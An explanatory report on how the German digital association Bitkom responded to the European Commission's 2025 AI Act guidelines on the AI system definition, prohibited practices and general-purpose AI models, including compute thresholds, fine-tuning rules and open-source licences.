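# Bitkom's responses to the European Commission's 2025 AI Act guidelines

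## What are the Commission's guidelines, and whom does Bitkom speak for?

Bitkom is Germany's main association of digital companies. It commented on three sets of European Commission guidelines, both before and after they were published. The guidelines explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Two of them, from February 2025, cover the definition of an AI system and the uses of AI that the Act bans. The third, from July 2025, covers companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind that services such as ChatGPT run on.

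### Systems and models under the AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) has been in force since 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. Most of them concern AI systems. Article 3(1), quoted in SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs. The outputs can be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and they must be able to influence physical or virtual surroundings. The system may adapt after deployment but need not. The rules on AI systems do not apply to software outside this definition, so the boundary matters even to companies that sell fairly ordinary statistical software.

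The Act sorts systems that meet its definition by risk. *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) lists four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The first level covers the practices prohibited by Article 5, which originally listed eight, including social scoring, emotion recognition at work and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover. High-risk systems are legal but must meet many requirements, and limited-risk systems are subject to transparency duties. The provider has most of the duties under the Act. It is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A deployer, which is a company or authority that uses the system in its work, has lighter duties.

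The AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. These models can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and other companies can build them into many different systems. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), they have separate rules because a company that builds a product on someone else's model has to understand the model to meet its own obligations. Providers must therefore write technical documentation for these downstream companies and, on request, for the authorities. They must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions.

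Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. These include risks to fundamental rights and safety, and loss of control over a model, according to the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training compute, the total amount of calculation used to train it, exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, and they cannot use the open-source exemption.

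Often a company other than the original developer changes a model before it reaches users, for example by fine-tuning it on its own data. This company, called a downstream modifier, can become a provider itself, and the July guidelines cover when this happens.

### Why the Commission writes guidelines, and how much they weigh

The European Commission concedes that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model names factors in general terms, without specific criteria that a company could use to check its own model. Article 96 requires the Commission to fill such gaps with guidelines on putting the law into practice. The current text, on the Commission's *Article 96* page, lists the prohibited practices and the definition of an AI system as subjects, but not general-purpose models. The list is illustrative, however, and the Commission based the July guidelines on the general mandate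 in the article's first paragraph.

Article 96 also requires the Commission to give particular attention to small and medium-sized companies, and lets it revise guidelines whenever it, a member state or the AI Office (the Commission's supervisory unit for AI) sees a need. An association that dislikes a guideline can therefore keep arguing for changes after publication. The Commission has since adopted guidelines on the transparency duties of Article 50, which apply from 2 August 2026.

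The Commission's guidelines do not bind companies, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with final authority. The Commission said this about its guidelines on banned practices in *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), and repeated it in July. In *The Commission publishes guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), it also calls the definition guidelines non-binding and promises to update them based on practical experience.

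The weight of a non-binding text depends on who enforces the rule it interprets. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and it announced in the July guidelines that it would base its enforcement on the interpretation they contain. A provider that follows a different interpretation is relying on the Court to side with it against the Commission. National market surveillance authorities have the main responsibility for enforcing the bans and could in principle interpret Article 5 in their own way, but in practice they have good reason to follow the Commission. For example, Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, bases its public account of the bans, *Prohibited practices*, on the guidelines, while reminding readers that these are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

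There was also a limit to what lobbying over such guidelines could achieve. In the introduction to its 2024 consultation, the Commission pointed out that the Act had already fixed the legal concepts and asked for practical examples and use cases. ACM (2024), a society of computing professionals, reproduced that introduction in its submission. Respondents could hope for a helpful example, a clearer boundary or a more generous reading of a vague word, but changing the law itself took an amendment, such as the Digital Omnibus of July 2026.

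### Two rounds of guidelines

The Commission held one public consultation for the two February documents and another for the July document, each lasting about four weeks. *Opened consultation on Commission’s guidelines*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of digital regulation, gives the dates of the first consultation.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 November to 11 December 2024 | Consultation on the AI system definition and the prohibited practices | Digital Policy Alert |
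| 2 February 2025 | The definition, the bans and a duty to ensure AI literacy begin to apply | European Commission |
| 4 February 2025 | Commission publishes the guidelines on prohibited practices | European Commission |
| 6 February 2025 | Commission publishes the guidelines on the AI system definition | European Commission |
| 22 April to 22 May 2025 | Consultation on general-purpose AI models | European Commission |
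| 30 June 2025 | Commission presents an earlier version of the text to the member states in the AI Board | European Commission |
| 18 July 2025 | Commission publishes the guidelines on general-purpose AI models | European Commission |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose AI model providers begin to apply | European Commission |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce these duties begin | European Commission |
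| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 | European Commission |

In February 2025, the Commission issued its guidance on the AI Act's bans days after they took effect. Agence Europe's *First rules of AI Act come into force* (2025) remarked on the Commission's slowness the day after the bans began. Though short, the delay meant that no company could use the Commission's interpretation to prepare for them.

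The February text on the bans was also provisional. With its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2025), the European Commission approved the content of a draft and postponed formal adoption until translations into all the EU's languages were ready. The guidelines would be "applicable" only from then on. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) dates the adoption to July 2025, which fits the Bundesnetzagentur's date of 29 July for the complete set of translations. Companies therefore worked for almost six months with a text whose content the Commission had approved but not formally adopted.

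Providers of general-purpose models got their guidelines fifteen days before their duties began. That left companies little time to work out whether they counted as providers, although the Commission could not enforce the duties for another year.

The guidelines appeared in the same weeks as the Code of Practice, a separate document that independent experts handed to the Commission on 10 July 2025. The code contains measures that providers of general-purpose models can adopt voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, while the guidelines deal with who has to comply. Bitkom's (2025) statement of 10 July was about the code, not the guidelines.

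### Bitkom's members and how they reach a position

Bitkom had 2,286 member companies at the end of 2024. Its first transparency report, *Transparenzbericht 2025* (2025), counts more than 1,300 medium-sized firms, around 750 start-ups and "almost all global players" among them. Of the members, 82.7% are headquartered in Germany, 8.1% in the rest of Europe and 6.3% in the United States. Full membership requires a seat or a permanent establishment in Germany, so foreign groups can join through their German operations.

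These percentages count companies regardless of size, so a start-up with five employees counts as much as Microsoft. Each full member also has one vote in the general assembly, whatever its size or fees. But the 100 largest contributors, about 4% of the membership, pay almost half of all membership fees. Bitkom presents this as proof of its independence from any single company, which is fair, but it does not rule out that large companies as a group have more influence than small ones. The presidium, the association's leading body, had fifteen members when Bitkom wrote the report. They included the heads of Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, and of Microsoft's German subsidiary, as well as senior managers from SAP, Deutsche Telekom and Bosch.

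Bitkom drafts its policy positions in more than 100 committees, most of them working groups to which every member may send representatives. The groups are supposed to look for consensus. When they cannot find it, a voting rule decides both whether the position passes and how much of the disagreement outsiders get to see:

- If less than 10% of the participating members vote against a proposal, it passes and Bitkom does not mention the minority view.
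- If between 10% and 33% vote against it, the proposal passes and a footnote points to the minority view.
- If more than 33% vote against it, the proposal fails, and the members can ask the presidium for a final decision.

In a vote among forty companies, three dissenters would go unmentioned in the published paper, four would get a footnote, and fourteen could block the paper. The percentages refer to members who take part in the decision, not to all 2,286 members. A Bitkom paper on the AI Act therefore represents the view of a large majority of the companies that took part, and a paper without a footnote may still have had a few opponents.

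The AI Act puts Bitkom's members in different positions. Some develop large models, some adapt other companies' models for their own products, and many only use finished systems. Developers have less work if they owe their customers little documentation, but companies that build on their models need that documentation for their own compliance. Fine-tuning raises a similar conflict. A lenient rule spares the company that adapts a model from becoming a provider, but the original developer may fear that it will have to answer for changes it did not make. Companies that only use software have little stake in either dispute and may care more about whether their existing tools count as AI systems. Members probably share an interest in a narrow definition of AI systems, since it means less work for nearly everyone. A rule that lets a third of the participants stop a proposal favours such shared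 demands over those that shift a burden from one member to another.

### The guidelines as a declared lobbying aim

German law requires organisations that lobby the federal parliament or government to register their aims. Bitkom first filed its entry in the Lobbyregister, *Konkretisierung des AI Acts auf EU-Ebene* (2026) ("Specifying the AI Act at EU level"), on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the Commission opened its first consultation. In it, Bitkom declares that it is working with political actors at federal level towards guidelines for interpreting the AI Act that are workable in practice and legally certain. The entry lists the Code of Practice and the technical standards for high-risk systems as separate items. This wording dates from June 2026, and Bitkom may have revised it since the first filing, so the entry is better evidence of Bitkom's aim in 2024 than of the exact terms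 it used then.

Bitkom's entry in the German lobby register is relevant to the Commission's guidelines because the member states sit on the AI Board. The Commission presented its draft on general-purpose models to the Board before publication, and a German government that shared Bitkom's concerns could raise them there. The full entry, Lobbyregister's *Bitkom e.V* (2026), puts Bitkom's spending on lobbying in 2025 at a little over 5.15 million euros and its lobbying staff at the equivalent of about 24 full-time posts. These totals cover 222 separate legislative and regulatory projects, from school funding to 6G networks, so they show little about how much effort Bitkom devoted to the guidelines.

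Bitkom made more specific requests in its transparency report, calling on the Commission to draw up the guidelines without delay, clarify various legal terms, and explain how the AI Act fits with existing sector-specific laws. Its stated aim was to avoid double regulation and additional bureaucracy.

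## What did Bitkom say about the AI system definition and the prohibited practices?

Bitkom made its main public comment on the two February guidelines on 31 January 2025, the Friday before the bans took effect. The guidelines had not yet been published, and the comment is mostly about the lack of guidance. No submission by Bitkom to the late 2024 consultation is known. The German lobby register does contain such papers from other organisations, including the German Bar Association (Deutscher Anwaltverein), whose *Praxisbeispiele/Anwendungsfälle für Leitlinien zur europäischen KI-VO* (2024) covers practical cases for both guidelines. Bitkom's own entry on the subject has no paper attached.

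### The statement of 31 January 2025

In Bitkom's press release *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), Susanne Dehmel, a member of Bitkom's management, complained that it was unclear which applications the bans covered and that they affected more than the clearly problematic ones. She also said the Commission's guidance was coming too late for companies with borderline products, which would find out that Friday whether they could keep their systems on the market or had to withdraw them over the weekend. She did not name any such product.

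Many others also complained about unclear scope. In its report on the consultation, the European Commission (2025) recorded that respondents wanted more precise definitions of "adaptiveness", "inference" and "autonomy", and feared that the Act would accidentally cover traditional software. Among the bans, they worried most about emotion recognition, social scoring and biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by traits inferred from their bodies. The Commission warned that the respondents may not represent the people most affected by AI, so the report is better evidence of what organised interests found unclear than of public opinion. Still, the Commission then wrote well over a hundred pages about eight bans, which strongly suggests that their wording was not obvious.

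Only some of the bans go beyond plainly harmful uses. Manipulative techniques are illegal only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Social scoring is illegal only if it leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. The ban on emotion recognition at work has no such condition, so it applies even to an employer who wants to spot burnout early, unless the purpose counts as medical or safety-related. Dehmel was therefore right about this ban, but its breadth was deliberate. In the Act's recitals, the legislators cite doubts about whether software can read emotions reliably across cultures and individuals, and the employer's power over staff, which are both reasons that also apply to well-meant tools.

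Dehmel was too optimistic about the timing. The Commission published nothing that Friday. Its guidelines on the bans came out the following Tuesday and those on the definition on Thursday, so companies with borderline products had neither over the weekend. The Commission also missed its own target, having announced in *Commission launches consultation on AI Act prohibitions and AI system definition* (2024) that the guidelines would help companies comply ahead of 2 February 2025. Companies did have the wording of Article 5, which had been public since July 2024. Some authorities also offered help. Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI), for example, explained the new duties on 30 January in *KI-VO* (2025).

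The warning about a weekend withdrawal is weaker. A company that kept selling a banned system after 2 February broke the law, but the Act's rules on fines applied only from 2 August 2025, which was also the deadline for member states to name their supervisory authorities. Until then, the main legal risk was a private lawsuit. The Commission points out in the guidelines that affected people could ask a national court for an injunction.

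In Germany the gap lasted much longer. Dehmel complained in the same statement that the country had no supervisor to answer companies' questions about AI literacy. According to Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), the Bundestag planned to pass the law naming the authorities on 11 June 2026, more than sixteen months after the bans took effect. The lack of a supervisor was a problem for companies that wanted advice, but it also meant there was no German AI authority to order a product off the market.

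Bitkom reacted briefly to the published guidelines in its *Cheat Sheet Digitalpolitik* (2025), a policy overview of 14 February, which notes that both had appeared and does not criticise their content. Bitkom asked the Commission to produce the remaining guidelines immediately. The overview lists planned guidelines on the boundary of the high-risk category and on overlaps with sector-specific rules such as medical device law. It records that Bitkom had commented on the Code of Practice three times, but lists no comments on the February guidelines. The lack of criticism does not imply approval, since the overview has only a few lines for each topic and Bitkom repeated its demand for the remaining guidelines in the same words in the transparency report four months later.

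### What counts as an AI system

The Commission's April 2021 proposal defined AI systems using a list of techniques that included ordinary statistical methods. The EU institutions argued over the definition, and the Council and the Parliament each settled on their own version. Bitkom wrote a position paper, *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), for the final negotiations between them. The adopted definition has no list of techniques.

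Companies had to apply this definition before the Commission had explained it. In October, Bitkom (2024) published an implementation guide that starts with checking whether a product is an AI system and goes through the features of the legal definition. The Commission published its own interpretation more than three months later.

In the guidelines, the Commission breaks the definition into seven elements that follow the wording of Article 3(1), including a requirement that the system pursue explicit or implicit objectives. Because adaptiveness is optional, a model that stops learning once it is on sale can still be an AI system. Most of the other elements describe almost any software, so whether a system qualifies depends mainly on inference. The Commission counts two families of techniques as inference. Machine learning systems learn from data, while logic- and knowledge-based systems reason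 from facts and rules that people have encoded. The Commission also describes four kinds of software that fall outside the definition because their capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their output is too limited.

| Software outside the definition | Example |
|---|---|
| Tools that speed up established optimisation methods | A model that approximates slow calculations in a weather simulation |
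| Basic data processing | A spreadsheet, or a database search for everyone who bought a certain product |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that compares moves using fixed evaluation rules |
| Simple prediction | A forecast of tomorrow's temperature based on last week's average |

These examples help a company whose software resembles one of them, but they are less useful for logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating probabilities, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The Commission had named this method in a consultation question, which is reproduced in the reply from AFME, an association of financial firms. In the guidelines, the Commission mentions linear and logistic regression as established optimisation methods and excludes systems that merely accelerate or approximate them. But a bank's scoring model that learns its weights from past loans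 also fits the Commission's description of supervised machine learning. A bank could therefore cite the guidelines to argue either that its model is an AI system or that it isn't. Assessing people's creditworthiness is a high-risk use under the Act, so the answer determines whether the model is subject to a long list of duties or none. The German financial industry was still disputing the definition in a paper of April 2026, more than a year after the guidelines came out.

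Some respondents wanted a broad definition. CAIDP Europe, the European branch of the advocacy organisation Center for AI and Digital Policy, proposed covering any machine-based system whose outputs "may mimic human behaviour and can influence physical or virtual environments". This definition requires neither autonomy nor inference. It would avoid the argument over logistic regression, since a scoring model would count however it worked, but a spreadsheet that produces a sales forecast might also count. The Commission could not have adopted it in guidelines, because it would have replaced the wording of Article 3(1).

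### Emotion recognition in a call centre

The guidelines are much clearer about emotion recognition at work, such as when a company sells a program that listens to calls in a call centre and flags anger.

Whether the program is an AI system depends on how it detects anger. If a programmer set it to trigger an alert for any voice above a certain volume, it only carries out a human's instructions and the Act does not apply. If it learned from labelled recordings what anger sounds like, it is an AI system. The ban also applies only to systems that use biometric data, which includes a person's voice and face, so it does not cover software that only searches written transcripts for angry words.

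Whether the program is legal also depends on whose voice it analyses. Article 5 bans emotion recognition only in workplaces and educational institutions, and the Commission's guidelines allow a call centre to track its customers' anger or impatience, for example to help staff cope with them. Tracking the staff's emotions is illegal, and employers may not use webcams or voice recognition to do it, as BusinessWorld reported in *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers*.

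Although it is not obvious from the Act, the Commission accepts that a call centre may analyse its employees' voices for their personal training, provided that the results do not reach the human resources department or affect assessment, promotion or the employment relationship in general. But it interprets the exception for medical and safety reasons narrowly, so the exception does not cover general monitoring of stress at work or systems for detecting burnout or depression.

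A phone call has two speakers, so a program meant to detect customers' emotions can easily analyse the employee's as well. The Commission allows shops to use emotion recognition on customers if they make sure that it does not track employees, so a call centre presumably has to filter out its employees' speech. A harder case is an employer who uses customers' anger scores to set employees' bonuses. The ban does not seem to cover this, because the program does not infer the employees' emotions, even though the scores affect their pay.

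This example helps to judge Dehmel's warning. The seller of the program could have answered the main question from the Act alone, because Article 5 already limited the ban to work and education. The ban applies to systems that companies sell or use for the forbidden purpose, so the seller could have switched off the analysis of staff instead of withdrawing the whole program. According to datenrecht.ch, a website on data law, providers must rule out banned uses both technically and in their contracts.

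A company whose only product detects burnout among employees was in a worse position. It could have argued in good faith that its product served health and safety, and it learned that the Commission disagreed only when the guidelines came out, two days after the ban took effect. For such a company, Bitkom's complaint about late guidance was fair, even though nobody could fine the company for another six months.

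### The high-risk category and later changes to Article 5

Emotion recognition that is not banned is still on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), so the call-centre program for customers would need risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. The call centre would also have to tell customers that it was analysing their emotions.

In June 2025, *AI Act Simplification* (2025), Bitkom's recommendations for the simplification of the Act that the Commission had announced, asked for a narrower high-risk category for emotion recognition. This would not relax the ban, which covers different cases. A narrower category could spare the seller of the customer program a good deal of work, while analysing employees' emotions would remain illegal. The request required a change to the text of the Act, not just an interpretation of it.

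In February 2026, Bitkom's *Position Paper on the Digital Omnibus Package* put a fast-track "stop-the-clock" for the high-risk duties first on its list of priorities for the negotiations. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties in July 2026, to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The ban on emotion recognition at work has applied throughout.

The Act requires the Commission to assess once a year whether the list of bans needs changes. The Commission asked for input on this in a 2025 consultation mainly about high-risk systems, as the submission by Access Now, a digital rights organisation, shows. Only the Parliament and the Council can change the list, and they used the Digital Omnibus to add a ban to Article 5 on "nudification" apps, which generate fake nude images of real people, and on AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

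## What did Bitkom want from the general-purpose AI guidelines, and what did the Commission adopt?

Bitkom wanted to keep companies that only adapt someone else's general-purpose model from becoming providers. The final guidelines of July 2025 came much closer to this than the April draft. The Commission replaced a fixed compute limit for fine-tuning with one that rises with the training compute of the original model. It also made the compute threshold for normally counting as a general-purpose model ten times higher. It did not adopt Bitkom's own test for modified models or commit to reviewing its thresholds at fixed intervals. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, describes an "interesting evolution" of the Commission's position on several points.

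Bitkom sent the Commission detailed feedback on the draft, according to a footnote in its June 2025 paper on simplifying the AI Act, but no public copy of that feedback is known. The June paper is therefore the best evidence of what Bitkom wanted. It mainly proposes amendments to the Act, so the Commission could grant some of its requests in guidelines, but only the legislator could grant the others. Lobbyregister's *Anpassung des AI Acts* (2025) ("Amending the AI Act") lists a 19-page statement, apparently the same paper, which Bitkom sent to the parliamentary groups and members of the Bundestag on 17 June, almost four weeks after the consultation closed.

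Bitkom (2023) had already published a position paper on general-purpose AI during the negotiations on the Act, amid what it called a "heated debate".

### Compute as a first filter

The features that define a general-purpose model, its generality and range of tasks, are hard to measure. Recital 98 of the Act gives a rough guide: models with at least a billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) should qualify if their developers trained them on a large amount of data. It does not explain how much data is "large". In the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, the draft of April 2025, the office proposed to combine both quantities into training compute. For most large language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

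C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the compute in FLOP, P the number of parameters in use at each step, and D the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. One of the AI Office's examples, a model with 1.1 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens, comes to about 2 × 10²² FLOP. The AI Office used this model and three others to derive a threshold of 10²² FLOP, above which it would presume that a model able to generate text or images was general-purpose.

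This figure was rough. The four models ranged from 3 × 10²¹ to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, a factor of 40, and one billion-parameter language model fell below the threshold that the AI Office derived from the figure.

In a footnote about the forthcoming guidelines, Bitkom asked the Commission to consider a model's generality, functional breadth and context of risk in the assessment, as well as its training compute. Bitkom accepted compute as a "useful first filter" but not as a lasting measure on its own, because the technology was complex and changing fast.

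The AI Office had already proposed something close to this. Its draft made the presumption rebuttable, so the final test was a model's generality, which is nearly the same as functional breadth. The draft gave examples of models that exceeded the threshold but could probably fall outside the rules: one that could only transcribe speech, one that could only sharpen images, and one trained only on computer code. Conversely, a speech model that could match the range of a text model would count as general-purpose even though the presumption did not cover it.

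The European Commission's final *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set the threshold at 10²³ FLOP. The model must also be able to generate language, as text or speech, or to turn text into images or video. The Commission calls this criterion indicative, and a model that meets it but can only do a narrow task is not general-purpose. Of the four models from which the AI Office had derived its original threshold, only the image generator is above the new one.

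Neither version includes the context of risk, and the Commission probably could not have added it, because the definition in Article 3(63) depends on what a model can do and does not mention the danger of its use. Risk matters for the additional duties on models with systemic risk and for the separate rules on AI systems.

### The dispute over compute thresholds

The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2025), another industry association, was more critical than Bitkom of using compute as a criterion. It warned that a rigid threshold would create legal uncertainty for providers of business software and could misidentify which companies the law covers. It also pointed out that the AI Office had conceded that its approach would need updating. BSA asked instead for a flexible, risk-based approach with proportionate rules for downstream providers.

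The objection has some merit, since the AI Office itself called compute an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities. Its counting rules also exclude methods that improve a model only during use, such as software that lets it work through a task in several steps. So two models with the same training compute can differ a good deal in what they can do for a customer.

But a company can calculate compute before paying any lawyers. The AI Office offered two methods, the formula above and a calculation from the number of chips, their running time, their speed and how fully the company used them. It rejected benchmarks, which are standardised tests of a model's abilities, as too immature for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A flexible, risk-based approach would avoid some wrong results, but it could make it much harder for a small company to work out whether the rules applied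 to it.

AFME, the financial firms' association, took the more practical view. In its reply to the consultation, *Commission guidelines to clarify the scope of the general purpose AI rules*, it answered "YES" when the AI Office asked whether training compute was currently the best measure of how much a company had modified a model. But it wanted to exempt models fine-tuned for narrow tasks in a particular field, even if the fine-tuning exceeded the threshold. This is close to Bitkom's position. The Federation of German Industries (BDI), in *Simplifying the EU's Digital Rulebook*, also asked for clear definitions and thresholds for exempting fine-tuned models, so German industry did not oppose numerical thresholds in principle.

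### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

Bitkom's most important request was that a downstream company that modifies a model should become a provider only if the change was substantial and produced a new model with general-purpose capabilities. It argued that the Act was unclear about how the rules applied to companies that fine-tune a model, and that this uncertainty was deterring them from investing, but it gave no figures or examples.

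Bitkom addressed this request to the legislator, suggesting that it refine Recital 97 and add to Article 53. It warned that guidelines alone might not reassure companies. The concern was reasonable because the Court of Justice can disagree with the Commission's interpretation.

Some of what Bitkom feared was not in the draft. Bitkom wanted to protect companies from becoming providers "merely for deploying, fine-tuning or adapting models" for a particular field. But under the draft, a company that built a model into its product without changing it was the provider of an AI system, not the model. The AI Office also wrote that not every modification should turn a company into a provider.

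The draft's weakness was its fixed compute limit for separating small modifications from large ones. The AI Office set the limit at a third of its threshold for general-purpose models, or roughly 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, and reasoned that a modification of this size would significantly change a model's behaviour and capabilities. This is plausible for a model that had just reached 10²² FLOP, but the same fine-tuning adds only 0.1% to the compute of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

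The final guidelines set the limit at a third of the compute used to train the original model. If a modifier doesn't know this figure and can't estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is 10²³ FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model and 10²⁵ FLOP for one with systemic risk.

| Training compute of the original model | Limit for fine-tuning in the draft | Limit for fine-tuning in the final guidelines |
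|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |
| 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Unknown, no systemic risk | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The final limit is at least ten times the draft limit for any model above the new threshold of 10²³ FLOP.

### An example: fine-tuning with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP

Suppose a German software company takes a language model trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fine-tunes it on insurance documents with 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and sells the result. If the model has 70 billion parameters, the formula implies about 12 billion tokens of new text, compared with about 7 trillion in the original training. On Nvidia's A100, the chip used in the AI Office's calculations, the fine-tuning would take about 8,300 chip-hours, or five to six days on 64 chips.

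Under the draft, the company would have exceeded the limit of 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the AI Office would have presumed it to be a provider. Under the final guidelines, the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 200 times more than the company used. The same 64 chips would need almost three years to reach it. If the company did not know how much compute went into the original model, the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10²² FLOP would apply, and the company would still be well below it.

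The consequences of exceeding the limit were milder than Bitkom's paper suggests. Recital 109 of the Act limits a modifier's duties to its modification, and the AI Office followed this in the draft. The insurance software company would have had to document its fine-tuning, adopt a copyright policy for the documents it used and publish a summary of them, but it would not have had to reconstruct how the original developer trained the model. According to *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*, an account of the final text by the law firm Paul, Weiss, providers of models first sold after 2 August 2025 have to publish this summary immediately, using the Commission's template. These duties are still extra work for a small company whose fine-tuning took a week of computing.

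Under the draft, a company that used more than about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify a model with systemic risk would have had to assess the risks of the whole modified model anew. The same applied if the original model was trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP and the modification took the total above that, provided the company knew, or could reasonably be expected to know, the original figure. For example, a company that added 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ would have fallen under this rule. The AI Office assumed that few or no companies were making changes on this scale, and said it was planning ahead.

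### Where Bitkom's test would still give a different answer

Bitkom's test and the one-third rule agree about the insurance model, but not about every case.

A company might spend 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP adapting the same original model to chemistry. This is more than a third of the original compute, which suggests that the company is a provider under the Commission's criterion. Under Bitkom's test, the answer depends on what "a new model with general-purpose capabilities" means. If the finished model only has to retain such capabilities, the company is a provider, because a chemistry model can normally still translate a letter or summarise a novel. If the modification itself has to add general capabilities, the company is not a provider. Bitkom probably meant the latter, since it wanted to spare companies that adapt models to a particular field.

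The more literal reading would have changed very little, because one of the AI Office's examples already exempted a modifier whose finished model was no longer general-purpose. Companies would have gained something new only under the more generous reading, which Bitkom did not state explicitly in the June paper.

Bitkom's test could also be stricter than the Commission's. Some training methods greatly improve a model with little compute, such as rewarding it for correct solutions to mathematical and programming problems. If a company used 10²² FLOP on this and the model became much better at a wide range of tasks, the change might well be substantial and the capabilities new and general. The company would then be a provider under Bitkom's test, but its compute would be a hundred times below the limit under the one-third rule. The Commission could in principle look beyond the number, because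 its criterion is only indicative, but the company could argue strongly that it had relied on the published limit.

Bitkom's paper did not define "substantial," so a company could not have applied the test without further guidance and might have ended up asking the Commission for a number.

### Regular reviews and tests of capability

Bitkom expected any compute threshold to become outdated quickly, so it recommended reviewing the threshold for general-purpose models at least once a year and the one for systemic risk every six months. In the longer term, it wanted to supplement or replace compute with direct tests of dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and acting with advanced autonomy. These tests would need regular updates too, because a benchmark stops being useful once most models get nearly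 full marks.

The Commission could have granted the yearly review on its own, since the threshold for general-purpose models exists only in its guidelines. The AI Office wrote in the draft that the threshold was likely to change as technology developed. The final guidelines also allow for updates but set no timetable, so companies know less about when changes will come than they would with the yearly review Bitkom asked for.

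The systemic-risk threshold is different because Article 51(2) of the Act itself sets the presumption at 10²⁵ FLOP, and guidelines cannot change the Act. Article 51(3) lets the Commission adjust the number without a full amendment by adopting a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. Bitkom's six-monthly review was therefore possible under the existing law, but not through the guidelines.

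A review would not necessarily help Bitkom's members. More efficient training lets developers reach the same capabilities with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But as more companies pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the presumption starts to cover models that are no longer among the most capable, which is a reason to raise it. Bitkom did not say whether it expected the threshold to rise or fall.

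Bitkom's request for capability tests also had some basis in the Act. Article 51(1) already classifies a model by its "high-impact capabilities", assessed with technical tools that include benchmarks, and compute only creates a presumption that a model has them. Adding better tests would fit this structure. Replacing compute altogether would mean that the Commission learned about a dangerous model later, because developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training begins but can only test a model once it exists. In the draft, the AI Office relied on this early knowledge and expected developers to estimate their compute before the main training run and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate met the threshold. Bitkom left open whether tests should supplement or replace compute, and made both options conditional on better tests becoming available.

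### Open-source licences with rules on responsible use

Some developers release their models under licences that let anyone use and change them, except for certain harmful purposes. The best known are the Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). Bitkom feared that such licences would not count as "free and open-source" under the Act, so a developer who tried to prevent misuse would have more duties than one who released the same model without conditions. Bitkom asked for the simplification package to settle this, which was formally a request to the legislator, but the Commission could also address it through its interpretation of "open-source".

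The exemption frees providers from the documentation duties and, if they are based outside the EU, from having to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of training content.

The draft justified Bitkom's fear. The AI Office wanted to allow only licence conditions that required users to credit the original developer or pass the model on under comparable terms. A RAIL licence would not have qualified as open source, because it restricts how the model can be used, for example by banning its use for surveillance.

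The Commission was more lenient in the final guidelines. It still excludes licences that permit only research or non-commercial use, and those that require companies with more than a certain number of users to obtain separate permission. But it accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. This partly meets Bitkom's request. A clause against building weapons would probably be accepted, but a vague ban on "harmful" content might not be, so developers still have to check each licence.

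Bitkom also wanted open-source models to keep their exemption when another company retrains them and builds them into a proprietary product. It pointed out that the documentation for such components may be incomplete. The draft largely addressed this by dividing the roles. The original developer remained the provider of the original model and kept its exemption, while the company that built the product was responsible for its own system. A company that retrained the model heavily enough to become a provider would have had to document only its own changes.

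### Bitkom's priorities after July 2025

Bitkom registered its campaign to amend the Act in the German lobby register on 18 July 2025, the day the final guidelines came out. The Digital Omnibus offered a chance to seek such amendments, but Bitkom's February 2026 position paper opened instead with complaints about fragmented rules, excessive reporting obligations and data protection law. In a survey that Bitkom cites, 71% of companies wanted data protection law adapted to AI.
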